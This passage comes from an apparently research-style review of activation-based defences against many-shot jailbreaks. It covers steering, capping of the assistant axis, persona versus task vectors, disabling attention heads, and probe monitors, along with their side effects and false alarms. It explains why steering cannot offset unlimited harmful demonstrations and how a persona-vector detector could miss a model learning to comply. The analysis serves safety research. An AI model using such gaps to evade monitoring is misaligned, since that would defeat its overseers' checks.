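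### Why steering leaves the evidence in place

In Bigelow and colleagues' law, a fixed steering vector moves the crossover point but does not change how much evidence each demonstration supplies.

In the earlier example, where $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, going from 16 to 64 demonstrations adds $\sqrt{64} - \sqrt{16} = 4$ to the log-odds at any steering strength. To keep the behaviour as unlikely as it was with no demonstrations, a developer would have to steer by −4 at 16 demonstrations, −8 at 64 and −16 at 256. Real models can be steered only so far, so steering cannot offset an unlimited number of demonstrations.

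Stopping the accumulation would require a change in the evidence itself. One possibility is to reduce $\gamma$ to zero, so that the model no longer treats the demonstrations as evidence for the behaviour. Another is to make later demonstrations count for so little that their total has a ceiling. If demonstration number $n$ contributed $1/n^2$ to the log-odds, the total could never exceed 1.645. A model that started at −4 would then never show the behaviour more than 8.7% of the time, however long the prompt. (A higher $\alpha$ is therefore safer in this law, but less safe in Anil and colleagues' power law.)

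Capping is more promising in this respect, because the size of the push depends on how far the activations have drifted. A cap could work at any prompt length if demonstrations affected behaviour only through the assistant axis, but they probably work through other directions too, given that Bigelow and colleagues' steering vectors changed abruptly after the first demonstration. The jailbreaks in Lu and colleagues' main test used instructions to play a character rather than long runs of demonstrations, so the results don't show whether capping reduces the exponent.

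More is known about reversing changes caused by fine-tuning. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that training on different harmful datasets led to the same direction for general misalignment, which makes it easier to monitor or suppress. Vetter and colleagues returned harmful models almost to normal by steering persona features.

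Steering sometimes reverses the change only partly. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Steering the model towards honesty lowered that rate only to between 21% and 24%, even though it raised the model's score on an honesty test to 75–79%, above the 56% it had before the harmful training.

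### Persona directions are not task vectors

Persona vectors and task vectors are both directions in a model's activations. A persona vector changes how the model answers many kinds of questions, while a task vector makes it apply one rule to a new input.

Demonstrations of opposites produce a task vector, but there is no reason to expect these demonstrations to make the model more toxic or less like the Assistant. Harmless facts about Hitler can change the model's persona without demonstrating any harmful task. In other cases, the task and the persona may overlap. For example, yes/no answers to personality questions show both a character and a simple rule for choosing the next word.

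Harmful demonstrations may work mainly through a task vector rather than a persona vector, though this is still unproven. If so, a detector based on persona vectors could miss that the model was learning to comply. Subtracting a persona vector might also change the tone of the answer without stopping the model from performing the demonstrated task.

### What editing activations costs

A steering vector rarely changes only one behaviour. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering affected 67 behaviours in three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and measured behaviours showed a side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The typical significant effect was only 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, but the largest exceeded a full point. Much of the pattern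 was a trade-off between longer, more elaborate answers and shorter ones.

Comparing the vectors in advance predicts these effects poorly. The cosine similarity between two steering vectors explained at most 19% of the variation in how strongly one behaviour affected another. Because similarity is symmetric, it cannot capture effects that depend on which behaviour is steered. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A vector's similarity to the refusal direction did not predict its effect on refusals either, so a developer cannot assume that a vector is safe because it is dissimilar to that direction. Ong and colleagues made better predictions by estimating how a vector's effect spreads through later layers. Without steering the model, they correctly predicted whether a behaviour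 would increase or decrease in 68–78% of the cases that their method flagged as major.

Suppressing attention heads could block the evidence from demonstrations more directly, but it could also remove the model's ability to learn from useful ones. Yin and Steinhardt found that disabling FV heads did the most damage to few-shot learning in the larger models. If a developer disabled those heads permanently, the model might resist harmful demonstrations but also lose the ability to learn a customer's categories or writing style. Disabling them only after an alarm would limit the damage to prompts that trigger it, so the amount of useful learning lost would depend on the rate of false alarms.

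None of the four benchmarks used to evaluate capping was designed to measure how well a model learns a new task from a long prompt. A fair test would compare learning curves on harmless tasks with and without capping, at the prompt lengths where it is supposed to give protection.

### False alarms on fiction and research

When harmful prompts are rare, even a monitor with a low false-alarm rate can raise more false alarms than correct ones. If 100 of a million prompts are harmful, a monitor that catches 90% of them and flags 1% of the rest will raise 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. For this reason, Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks when they set their thresholds.

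Misuse is harder to distinguish from legitimate work on a sensitive subject than from ordinary use. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, but 6.7% of harmless security questions (such as how a past data breach happened) and 11.5% of longer harmless conversations about security. They found that passing uncertain cases to a language model could reduce errors at a small fraction of the cost of using that model on every case.

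Fiction causes a similar problem for the assistant axis. Lu and colleagues found that requests to write in a particular voice moved models away from the Assistant, although writing conversations as a whole stayed within the normal range. A novelist who asks for a convincing villain wants the model to leave its normal persona, at least in the story.

Automatically correcting a model's activations could spoil its creative writing. *Many Are My Names* (2026) found that suppressing certain storytelling features brought the Assistant persona back into the text. Sometimes the Assistant commented on the story from outside, and sometimes the characters took on its style and mannerisms. Capping is a different intervention, but it also pushes models towards the Assistant persona, so developers should test it on creative writing before using it on every conversation.

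A safety researcher who puts 100 harmful demonstrations in a prompt to study their effect changes the model's behaviour, so the alarm may correctly detect the change but wrongly flag the researcher for misuse. A developer cannot tell from the activations whether a user has a good reason for such a prompt, and would need other information, such as an approved research account.

### From open models to frontier models

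Lu and colleagues did not test any frontier models. Two of their three models had no reasoning training, and the third, Qwen, ran with reasoning switched off. All three used all their parameters for every token, unlike many newer models. The main direction of variation between roles was very similar in all three, which gives some reason to expect an assistant axis in other models. There is less reason to expect the same vector, layers and floor to work in them, since a floor chosen for English did not suit even the same model in other languages.

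Reasoning may also make early readings less useful. A score taken at the last prompt token describes the model before it reasons, and a long chain of reasoning could move the model towards or away from the demonstrated behaviour. Developers would probably have to keep measuring while the model reasons and answers.

Monitoring activations is practical in large commercial systems. Google has deployed probes in versions of Gemini that the public uses, and they add very little computation because the model computes the activations anyway. But these probes are classifiers trained to recognise one kind of misuse, so their success does not show that a persona vector would detect a gradual change of character in such a model, or that editing its activations would be safe. Outside researchers can't easily check either possibility, because they rarely have access to the activations of commercial models.
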